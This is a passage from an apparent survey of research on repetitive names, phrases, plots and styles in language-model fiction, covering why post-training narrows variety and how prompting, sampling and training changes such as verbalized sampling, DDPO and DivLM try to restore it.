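| felt profound sense | 550 |

Very large ratios can mislead, because they often arise when a phrase is extremely rare in human text. Suppose people use a phrase once in 10 million words and a model uses it once in 10,000. The ratio is 1,000, but a reader of the model's 1,000-word stories would see the phrase in only about one in ten. A familiar pattern with a small ratio can be more noticeable. For example, sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were at most 6.3 times as common in models' writing as in people's.

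Another problem with the ratios for single words is that the human figures come from wordfreq, a database that covers many kinds of text besides fiction. Words like "shimmer" and "stammer" are more common in stories than in news reports, so a human novelist would also seem to overuse them. The ratios for longer phrases are more reliable because their baseline consists of Reddit stories and older books from Project Gutenberg. However, the older books may make modern phrases look rarer than they are.

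Many models overuse the same phrases. Paech and colleagues compared lists of the most overused phrases from 67 models and found "voice barely whisper", as in "her voice barely above a whisper", on 69% of them. One version of Mistral Small used it 62 times in its answers to 96 prompts. Phrases can also recur within a single work. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a model-written book that contains "despite these challenges" 16 times.

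Mozo Quesada and colleagues also counted how often sentences began with the same four words. After the first sentence of a story, the most common English opening was "With a deep breath", which 17 of the 20 models used. All 20 used a common Spanish opening, "al llegar a la" ("on arriving at the"). But the researchers had no human stories for comparison, and such an ordinary phrase would probably appear in any large collection of Spanish fiction.

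### Kinds of character

Characters with different names can still be the same kind of person. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies protagonists by eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple, changing or static, and closed or open. A character is closed if their story reaches a clear resolution and open if important questions about them remain.

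The study used 200 human stories from Reddit, divided equally among domestic fiction, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a prompt based on each story, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts. The models were GPT-4o mini and various sizes of Llama, Phi and Mistral, all from January 2025 or earlier. Llama 3.3 70B then classified the protagonists.

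For seven of the eight pairs, most protagonists written by people and most written by models were of the same type. The exception was closure, as most human stories left the protagonist's story open, while models more often closed it. The models' protagonists were also more likely to change during the story and to be stylized, meaning exaggerated or based on a familiar type such as the wise old man. Larger and smaller models wrote much the same kinds of protagonist.

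Some of these findings are more secure than others, because the classifier's agreement with human labels varied. In a test on 100 stories, it disagreed with them 13% of the time on whether a character changed, 22% on closure and 30% on stylization. The closure result fits the comparison of longer stories, in which models' endings more often brought inner understanding or acceptance. But closure alone doesn't make characters alike, because stories can close with events as different as a wedding and a funeral.

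People's protagonists were also similar to one another in some ways. Both groups overwhelmingly wrote characters who were coherent, fully described and easy to understand. Brei and colleagues suggest this may be because they studied only protagonists, who are usually the most developed characters.

### Is this tail collapse?

Two readers would count names the same way, apart from disputes about surnames. In the models' stories, a few names account for a large share of the characters. On average, a model's most common name made up 21% of its named characters, and its top five made up 46%. There is no human collection of the same size to compare with these figures. The Reddit and registry figures make it very likely that the names people choose are more varied, but no one has measured by how much.

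The most common names overlap only partly between models. Elara, Elias or Leo was the most common name for 13 of the 19 models in the average, but several of these were versions of the same model. In the lighthouse study, Gemini used Elias most often, GPT-5.4 Mini used Mara and OLMo used Elara. Switching models would therefore often avoid a particular name, but it would rarely avoid the oak tree, which nearly every model names.

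The evidence on phrases includes a comparison with human writing and shows strong overlap between models. A high ratio of model use to human use shows that a model overuses some phrases, but not that rare ones have disappeared. A character usually has only one name, but a story has room for hundreds of phrases, so it can include an overused phrase and still contain fresh ones.

The eight pairs of character types are too broad to reveal a long tail, since very different protagonists can match on all eight.

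### A blemish or a symptom?

A repeated name can seem trivial, because a writer can change it in seconds. *NOVELTYBENCH* doesn't count a story as different if only the characters' names have changed. Fixing the names also made little difference to readers in a small blind test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. Three people, including one of the researchers, compared ordinary stories with stories named by the strict method. They found the new names more natural in 6 of the 8 comparisons that had a winner, but the ordinary stories more creative in 7 of 10. Either result could easily be due to chance.

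A repeated name often comes with other repeated choices. In the lighthouse study, 49% of the stories combined a name, a job and a place that were all on a list of 61 common words. Some names also tend to appear together. When Brzozowski and Chung asked nine Claude versions for a fictional pair, about 26 of the 270 answers paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen, compared with about 13 expected if the two names were chosen independently.

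Repeated names can also matter outside the story. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes how the character spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. Brzozowski and Chung found the name Elena Vasquez listed as an author on 77 fabricated papers in Zenodo, a public research archive.

Varied names are poor evidence of varied stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never used Elias, Mara or Elara, yet it wrote about lighthouses more than any other model in the study, and 56% of its stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In plot comparisons, Thennal D K and Hatzel found models' stories alike in theme, events and outcome.

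Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not claim that their method produces more creative stories. When they dropped the five required things from the prompt, the stories became more alike whatever the characters were called, a problem they leave open. They predict that the balloon effect applies to phrases too, so that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer", but they haven't tested this. They also don't know how often names should recur. They suspect that their strict method reuses names less than human authors do, but the study has no human baseline to test this.

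## Why models repeat themselves

Researchers have blamed this repetition on the tastes of the people who rate models' answers, on the example stories that models learn from, and on particular stages of training. These explanations can all be true. For instance, a model could learn certain names and plots from a few examples, and a later stage of training could make it use them far more often.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

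In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the raters whose choices guide preference tuning have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. (A different Zhang and colleagues made *NOVELTYBENCH*.)

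The mathematical version starts with p(y), the probability that the model gave to an answer y before preference tuning. The reward that raters give the answer has two parts:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α ln p(y)

The second part is higher for more probable answers, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is 0, raters care only about quality.

Preference tuning then looks for the probabilities that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. The size of the penalty depends on a number called β. This problem has a known solution, which is to multiply each old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to one. Because e^(α ln p(y)/β) equals p(y)^(α/β), the new probabilities are proportional to:

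p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Tuning then raises their old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters have the bias. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and the user didn't choose it.

Suppose three equally good plots have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two stories share a plot rises from 38% to 50%.

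The effect is much larger when there is a long tail of rare options. Suppose one popular plot has a probability of 10% and 90 rare plots have 1% each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% raises the popular plot to 53%, and cubing them instead raises it to 92%. A fairly mild preference for the familiar could therefore cause the tail of rare plots to collapse.

These examples treat each plot as a single text, but a writer can tell the same plot in many ways. The formula favors the individual texts that were most probable, so material with one standard wording has an advantage. That might help explain why ChatGPT so often told old jokes word for word, though *Verbalized Sampling* doesn't test this.

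*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, then checked whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured predictability with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, far too high to be due to chance. With an α of 0.57, if one answer's tokens were typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's, raters would prefer it about 64% of the time.

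This is good evidence that raters favored predictable answers, but not that they did so because the answers were familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more predictable and more helpful. The 0.57 also doesn't measure how much tuning narrows a model's output, because the test used the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. For a 300-token story, the same effect would correspond to an α of only about 0.002, so the power could be barely above 1 unless β is also tiny.

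The formula also shows that models could become repetitive without any typicality bias. For example, if two plots start out equally likely but raters value one 0.2 points more, a model tuned with β = 0.1 will choose that one 88% of the time. If raters consistently like warm endings slightly more, the tuned model could end almost every story that way.

### A few thousand stories

If preference tuning only strengthened a base model's existing preferences, the tuned model's favorites should have been common in the base model's training data. Elias and the lighthouse don't seem to have been. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno looked for the source of the pattern in OLMo 3's published training data.

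Hamilton and Mimno searched training text for 11 words that were especially common in their 20,000 model-written stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven jobs such as keeper, baker and mayor, and the word "lighthouse". At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. To separate fiction from other training text, they trained a small classifier on passages that a language model had labeled. In a test, the classifier found 98% of the fiction, though about a quarter of the passages it selected weren't fiction. They then counted how often each word occurred per million words.

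| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Stories by OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

All four words were more common in the post-training fiction than in the pretraining fiction, so the post-training data is the more likely source. But OLMo used them much more often than they appeared in either set. "Lighthouse" was more than 190 times as common in OLMo's stories as in its post-training fiction.

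Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) contained at least one of the 11 words. Any story with a baker or a librarian counted, so not all of these were lighthouse stories. The share was 3.0% in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference tuning and 10.9% for a final stage of reinforcement learning.

The higher share in the preference data suggests that preference tuning may have led models to favor the name Elias, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. Preference tuning trains a model on the difference between the preferred and rejected stories. If the rejected stories mentioned Elias just as often, the pairs would have done little to make the model use the name more.

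Much of the other post-training fiction was fan fiction, and some of it had crude humor or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which would leave them with gentle stories about lighthouse keepers. This may be part of the explanation, but it could raise the share of stories with the 11 words from 4% to 88% on its own only if training eliminated more than 99% of the other stories.

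Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain how often models use them. They also didn't retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, which would directly test whether those stories are the source of the pattern. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe this study as tracing the pattern all the way to its source documents.

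Typicality bias could supply the missing amplification. Suppose the fine-tuning examples made Elara five times as likely as the next name. If preference tuning then squared the probabilities, Elara would become 25 times as likely. The raters' bias would strengthen a preference that the model had learned from the examples. Neither study tests this combination.

### How stories change at each stage of training

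In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo 32B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They cut off 3,353 human-written stories at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through. Each version wrote five continuations from each point, at a temperature of 1.2.

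The researchers measured three features:

- **Topic:** They measured how far each sentence's embedding was from the previous one's, then how much these distances varied within a story. A low score means that the story moves between topics in steps of similar size, while a high score means that it lingers on some subjects and jumps abruptly to others.
- **Emotion:** A classifier labeled the main emotion in each sentence.
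- **Style:** They used embeddings designed to reflect how a passage is written rather than what it is about.

The table shows the results for the 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Measure | People | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences with surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
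| Sentences with conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style across stories (people = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style among five continuations (base model = 1) | n/a | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The base model wrote stories with far more conflict than the human ones, and its style varied wildly. Post-training toned this down too much. The finished model's stories had less conflict and surprise than the human ones, and many more neutral sentences.

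The last row comes closest to measuring within-model repetition, since it compares continuations of the same opening. Most of the loss in that row occurred during preference tuning. A related measure is the average distance between pairs of continuations. Fine-tuning raised it slightly, to 1.14 times the base model's level, and preference tuning cut it to 0.73 times. Both measures concern style, so they don't show whether the continuations repeated the same events.

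The effect of fine-tuning is harder to isolate, because the base model got only the opening of the story, while the later versions also got an instruction to continue it in the same style. Li and colleagues checked this by giving the base model a similar instruction. Its variation in style on the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times, compared with 0.52 times for the fine-tuned model. The prompt therefore accounted for most of the apparent effect of fine-tuning on style for those stories. The instruction made little difference to style for the other two groups of stories, and it didn't make topic changes more uniform in any group.

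Li and colleagues also compared base and finished versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. On the *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences with surprise, curiosity or conflict was 22 to 33 percentage points lower in the finished versions. The decline is not unique to OLMo, but these comparisons can't show which training stage caused it.

### Fine-tuning or preference tuning?

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. Parikh's one-word census found the largest loss at supervised fine-tuning. Thennal D K and Hatzel's results suggest that preference tuning matters more, since a higher temperature made the fine-tuned OLMo's stories more varied but had little effect on the preference-tuned versions. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it.

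Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) argue in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that where diversity collapses depends on the training data. They followed two versions of OLMo 3 7B through the same three post-training stages. The Think version reasons before it answers, and its fine-tuning examples all came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version answers directly, and its training data came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

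On average across 15 kinds of task, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity at fine-tuning and another 4% at preference tuning. Instruct's losses were more evenly split, at 38% and 23%. Both kept a little over a third of the original diversity.

Stories were less evenly split. The researchers generated 16 stories for each of 500 prompts and measured the average distance between the stories' embeddings, where 0 means identical.

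| Version | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
| Instruct | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

Fine-tuning accounted for 88% of Think's total loss of variety and 78% of Instruct's. But fine-tuning can also increase variety. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, and this second round of examples raised the score from 0.240 to 0.276. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such recoveries to the broader range of sources. That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning. The finished Think model still scored only 0.245 when the researchers stopped it from reasoning first, so the reasoning itself wasn't the main problem.

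They also tested base models trained directly with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, without fine-tuning or preference tuning. These models kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, so training with rewards doesn't have to make stories more alike. But it didn't improve the stories in this case. A model judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for stories by the finished Think and Instruct models.

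These results conflict with *Narrative Flattening* on stories, even though both studies used OLMo models. One likely reason is that Karouzos and colleagues' embeddings mainly reflect what a story is about, while Li and colleagues' reflect its style. The tasks also left the models different amounts of freedom, since a half-finished story already has characters and a setting, which a model given only a short prompt has to choose. Fine-tuning may therefore narrow what a model writes about, while preference tuning narrows how it writes. The one-word census fits this explanation, since a single word has content but hardly any style. But the studies also used different model sizes and temperatures, so a proper test would apply both measures to the same stories.

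If fine-tuning causes most of the loss of variety, typicality bias can't be the main direct cause, because raters don't choose between answers at that stage. It could still have an indirect effect, because many fine-tuning examples come from chatbots that have already gone through preference tuning, and a new model may copy habits that raters encouraged in an older one. This could also help explain why different models give similar answers, since developers who use the same chatbots to write their examples would pass on the same habits.

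### Counting only the good stories

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that post-training increases diversity. They compared base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 100 story prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair then received a score:

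quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2. A pair scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.07. If a tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6, a pair scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.26. The tuned model's score is more than three times as high, although its stories are only half as different from each other.

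Something similar happened in the experiment. The table gives each change in standard deviations. Changes above 0.8 count as large.

| Change | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of content | Variety of content, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From base to post-trained models | +2.02 | +1.65 | −3.60 | +1.50 |
| From fine-tuned to preference-tuned models | +2.36 | +1.48 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

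The study therefore agrees with the others that post-training makes the content of stories more alike. Diversity increased only when the score also rewarded quality. Wording became more varied while content became less varied, as Karouzos and colleagues also found. Their measure of varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell by almost two thirds. A study that measures diversity by counting different phrases could therefore report an increase even though the content of the stories has become more alike.

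The weighted score makes sense for someone who needs several usable stories. If only 10 of a base model's 100 stories are readable and all 10 are different, that person can choose from 10. A tuned model with 90 readable stories but only 20 different plots offers more choice, even though it repeats itself much more. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in computer programs, where they could check whether each one ran. Among working programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones, but so many more of their programs worked that they still produced a greater variety. The researchers didn't exclude bad stories and run the same test on the rest.

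Weighting by quality explains why Shypula and colleagues reported an increase in variety where others reported a decrease, but it doesn't settle the dispute over training stages. Without the weighting, variety of content fell substantially at both fine-tuning and preference tuning. The results can't show which drop was larger, because each effect size depends on how much the models in that comparison varied.

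The quality ratings also came from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. If it is biased toward familiar text, as the raters are, it will have rated the preference-tuned models' stories too highly. Some of the increase in weighted diversity would then reflect the same bias that may have made the stories alike.

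## What makes model writing more varied

A user who wants more varied stories can change the request. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can also change how it picks words, and a developer can change its training. All three approaches have made some kinds of output more varied, but few studies compared the results with human writing, and quality sometimes fell as variety increased.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

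Zhang and colleagues, who blame raters' typicality bias for mode collapse, propose a remedy that needs only a different prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They call this verbalized sampling, and it has three steps:

1. The model writes five jokes and puts a number next to each, such as 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05.
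2. A program rescales the numbers to add up to one, which raises the first joke's share to 0.43.
3. The program draws one joke according to these shares.

Asking a model for a list of jokes with their probabilities may produce more variety than asking for one joke, because even the model's most likely list contains several different jokes, while a request for one joke gets only the most likely joke. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they are not the ones it uses to choose tokens, but they can still be informative. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. Users can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering this limit produced more variety.

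To test the method, the researchers collected 30 texts per prompt from each model. They compared verbalized sampling with 30 separate requests and with lists of five texts without probabilities. They skipped the drawing step and counted every text in the lists. They used embeddings to score diversity from 0 to 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality. People also rated how different the two texts in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table averages the automatic scores over ten models for jokes and nine for stories and poems, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

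| Text | Request | Diversity score | Quality score | Diversity, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | One at a time | 30.0 | 84.0 | 1.83 |
| Jokes | Plain list of five | 57.5 | 83.9 | 2.93 |
| Jokes | Verbalized sampling | 62.5 | 82.8 | 3.01 |
| Stories | One at a time | 22.3 | 59.7 | 2.74 |
| Stories | Plain list of five | 29.6 | 56.9 | 2.76 |
| Stories | Verbalized sampling | 34.7 | 56.5 | 3.06 |
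| Poems | One at a time | 11.4 | 61.9 | 1.90 |
| Poems | Plain list of five | 18.3 | 61.2 | 2.07 |
| Poems | Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 61.0 | 2.39 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounts for about 85% of the increase in the diversity score, so adding probabilities helped little. The probabilities seem to have mattered more for stories. People rated stories from plain lists as hardly more varied than stories requested one at a time, but they rated stories from verbalized sampling as more varied. That difference is uncertain, because each rating covers 30 pairs of texts by a single model, and most pairs had only one judge.

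The drop in quality depended on the model. GPT-4.1's stories lost about five points and GPT-4.1 mini's almost seven, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 hardly changed. Asking GPT-4.1 for further lists in the same conversation gave slightly more variety and lowered quality by less than one point. A model judge gave all these scores. The paper reports a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, but people rated only diversity, and the figure matches the increase for poems.

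More variety doesn't necessarily mean more originality. When the researchers asked for a joke about cars five times, they always got the same pun about a fork in the road. Verbalized sampling produced five different jokes, but one said that a Jedi drives a "Toy-Yoda", and another reused the "two-tired" pun that ChatGPT was already telling in 2023. The stories in the paper differ more. In all three ordinary responses to the opening "Without a goodbye", a woman called Elara vanished and her side of the bed was cold. With verbalized sampling, a friend emailed to say he was moving to Patagonia in one story, the last star went out in another, and a DJ collapsed at his turntables in another.

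The tests didn't include jokes, stories or poems written by people, so they can't show whether verbalized sampling brings models close to human diversity. On poems, the open model Tulu 3 70B after preference tuning kept 24% of its base model's diversity with ordinary requests and 67% with verbalized sampling.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt produced more diverse sets than asking for one or two at a time, though they used open-ended questions rather than stories. Together with the joke results, this suggests that for short texts, much of the benefit of verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list.

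### Five jokes for one user or one each for five

A person looking for ideas can read the whole list, but someone who wants a joke will use only one. Variety within a list may therefore do little to make jokes vary from user to user.

Suppose a model writes the same list of five jokes every time. The list is varied, but if two users each pick a joke from it at random, they have a 20% chance of getting the same one. That is higher than the 7.6% chance that two of ChatGPT's answers matched in 2023. If both users take the first joke, they will always get the same one.

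The diversity score would barely reflect this problem. Six copies of the list contain 30 jokes, which form 435 pairs, and only 75 of those pairs consist of the same joke twice. If any two different jokes counted as completely different, the score would be 83 out of 100.

Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument treats the model as always returning the same list, so all the variety comes from which answer is drawn from it. A list of five could then supply at most five different answers, however many people asked. Longer lists would supply more, but the researchers noticed that quality fell when a list was too long. Real lists probably differ from one another. To measure variety across users, the researchers would need to draw one joke from each of several hundred separate lists and count the repeats.

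### Random words and a choice of models

Another approach is to add something random to each request. Users who ask for the same thing then send the model different text, so their answers could vary even if the model always gave the same answer to the same text. In January 2026, Agrawal and Goyal tested this with requests for lists of ten items. They put a random word or sentence before each request. For example, a question about fruits high in vitamin C began with "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain."

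The effect varied greatly between models. With a random word, the typical number of different items in 100 lists rose from 18 to 35 for the small Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma's effective number of items, calculated from its average entropy, rose less, from 14.4 to 17.9 (3.85 to 4.16 bits), so most of the new items appeared only rarely. Using up to ten random words instead of one made no significant difference.

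The researchers also report that meaningless strings of letters help, but their figures for these are identical to those for random words, so one set may be a copying error. They didn't measure quality systematically or test the method on stories or jokes. A random word might affect a story more than a list of actors, because the model can build it into the plot, or it might only add an odd detail to the usual plot.

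Users can also switch models. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict which of 18 open models would give the best set of answers to each request. They scored each set of 50 by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. The best single model, a tiny version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, scored 23.8%. The program's choices scored 26.3%, and perfect choices would have scored 33.0%. The OLMo model gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, but their average quality was much lower than that of the perfect choices.

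### Changing how the model picks words

Raising the temperature makes unsuitable words more likely, and min-p sampling is meant to prevent this. At each step, the program discards every token whose probability is less than a fixed fraction (such as 0.1) of the most likely token's probability, then draws from the rest. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

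In the children's story where the fox had a probability of 0.6, the owl 0.3 and the newt 0.1, the cutoff is 0.06 and all three animals stay. If the fox has 0.98, the cutoff is 0.098, and the owl and the newt are removed. The method therefore allows choice when several options are likely and removes it when one is almost certain. How much this helps is disputed, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites a critique titled *Min-p, max exaggeration*.

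Min-p sampling only removes options, so any extra variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes usable. It can even remove an unusual plot. Suppose the next word after "The policeman" is "pointed" with a probability of 0.5 and "laughed" with a probability of 0.02. If the cutoff is 0.05, the model can't choose "laughed" as the next word.

Changing the words also often leaves the events of a story unchanged. Whether the policeman points, gestures or nods toward the second street on the left, the lost man gets the same directions. Even when the program draws a word that does change something, such as "newt", the model uses the word but may still tell its usual story, with a newt as the lighthouse keeper.

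The few tests on stories fit this account. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability, had no consistent effect on how similar the OLMo 3 7B models' narratives were. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models kept producing similar texts at high temperatures, including when they completed stories. They attribute part of this similarity to the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

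Thennal D K and Hatzel suspect that no method that works token by token will make plots much more varied, but they didn't test Avoidance Decoding, which was designed for stories. It lowers the probability of tokens that would make a new story resemble earlier ones. Because it compares stories, it might vary plots more than a method that considers only how probable each token is.

### Rewarding rare but good stories

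In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave more weight in training to good stories that differed from others written for the same prompt. Ordinary preference tuning gives good answers no extra weight for being unusual. They used stories from Reddit, where readers' votes showed which ones people liked.

For each story, they calculate its deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for that prompt. Suppose four people write about a new king. Three describe a nervous ruler, and their stories are 0.2 apart. The fourth sets the story underwater, 0.8 from each of the others. The underwater story has a deviation of 0.8, and each of the others has (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3, or 0.4. In the method that Chung and colleagues call DDPO, the training penalty for each pair of stories is:

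penalty = −δ × ln σ(β × (gain of better story − gain of worse story))

A story's gain is the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become since preference tuning began. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a fixed setting, and δ is the deviation of the better story. The formula is a standard form of preference tuning except for δ, which makes a pair won by the underwater story count twice as much as a pair won by a story about a nervous king. A strange story that readers disliked rarely gets this extra weight, because it rarely wins.

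Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, has the same aim but changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. According to Chung and colleagues, each pair has an unusual answer as the winner and an ordinary one as the loser.

Chung and colleagues report that the output of their best model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, was about as diverse as a collection of human stories and similar in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, models trained this way wrote texts that were 23% more diverse, but their quality scores fell by 5%. For a prompt about a trembling king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained Llama's stories included bear princes and an underwater setting.

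A later attempt to use DDPO went badly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, from October 2026, compares DDPO with DQO and the paper's own method, DivLM, on Llama 3.1 8B. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) designed DQO in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* to reward quality and differences in meaning together. Each version of the model wrote ten stories for each of 100 Reddit prompts.

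| Version | Average distance between stories | Share of human distance | Average on quality checks | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 | 42% | 92.2% | 72.6% |
| DQO | 0.135 | 45% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 79% | 53.4% | 1.7% |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 76% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| People | 0.297 | 100% | n/a | n/a |

DDPO's stories were the most varied by this measure, but hardly any were complete. The retrained model was trained on different data from the original study's, which may explain why the results conflict. Chung and colleagues had warned that quality falls when prompts have too few training stories each, and suggested fixes.

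DivLM starts by training the base model on a large collection of fiction. To make it follow instructions, the researchers take the difference between the ordinary assistant and its base model and add 60% of it to the newly trained model. A higher percentage improves quality but reduces diversity. At 40% or less, the model's writing wasn't good enough for the next stage, while at 100% the model stayed too close to the original assistant to become much more varied.

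With 60%, the stories were more varied than the original assistant's, but only 11% of them were complete. The next stage, reinforcement learning, fixes this. The model writes ten stories per prompt and earns rewards for each. A story earns a reward for adding to the group's variety of genres, tones, styles and names only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no comments about itself. This threshold stops the model from earning diversity rewards for nonsense.

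DivLM is the clearest case of a large increase in variety without a loss of quality. People who read sets of five stories gave it 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for diversity, while DQO got 4.01 for quality but only 2.82 for diversity. DivLM has been tested only on small models, and its stories were still much less diverse than human ones. With Gemma 2 9B, the distance between stories rose from 42% to 60% of the human level. The human stories had been filtered by readers' votes, and popular stories may differ from one another more than typical ones do.

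### Where the repetition goes

A remedy can reduce one kind of repetition but leave another in place or make it worse. One version of DivLM replaced the rewards for genre, tone, style and names with a single reward for distance between embeddings. Its stories were slightly further apart than those of the full method, at 0.230. But their mix of styles (whether a story relied mainly on description, action or dialogue) was less balanced than the original model's, scoring 0.237 compared with 0.291.

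Measures of diversity can also give short texts higher scores, so a model may appear more varied because it writes less. To avoid this, *Diverse, not Short* controls for length when choosing training pairs, and DivLM uses a length penalty.

Some kinds of sameness are harder to detect with standard measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories became less varied in their openings and emotional arcs even when developers used training methods meant to preserve diversity.

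Fixed instructions can replace one overused choice with another, as bans on common character names did. Every user who sends the same instruction pushes the model in the same direction. Random words avoid this problem because each user gets different words, but their effect on stories is unknown.

Few remedies have been tested on the plots of whole stories. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison, which included leading models, telling models to differ from earlier stories did little to vary the plots. Verbalized sampling did better when Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate plot variety, but the ratings covered only very short stories by DeepSeek-R1.

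DDPO and DivLM also produce whole stories, but neither method directly rewards different plots. DivLM could give a high reward to one quest told as a comedy, a romance and a horror story, with new names each time. Human ratings suggest that its stories differ more than that, but raters gave each set a single diversity score rather than rating plot separately. A stricter test would be to ask readers whether the plot of a DivLM story is closer to that of another DivLM story or to that of a story written by a person, as Thennal D K and Hatzel did for ordinary models.

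## What happens to variety when people write with models

The models discussed so far have mostly written alone. Many people use a model for only part of the work, such as suggesting a plot or finishing a draft, and they may add variety that the model lacks. Experiments can test this by measuring collective diversity, which is how much the texts written by a group of people differ from one another. In most experiments, people who had a model's help wrote texts that were somewhat more alike than those of people who didn't. The loss of variety is smaller when people do more of the writing themselves, and in some experiments it disappeared.

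### The first major experiment

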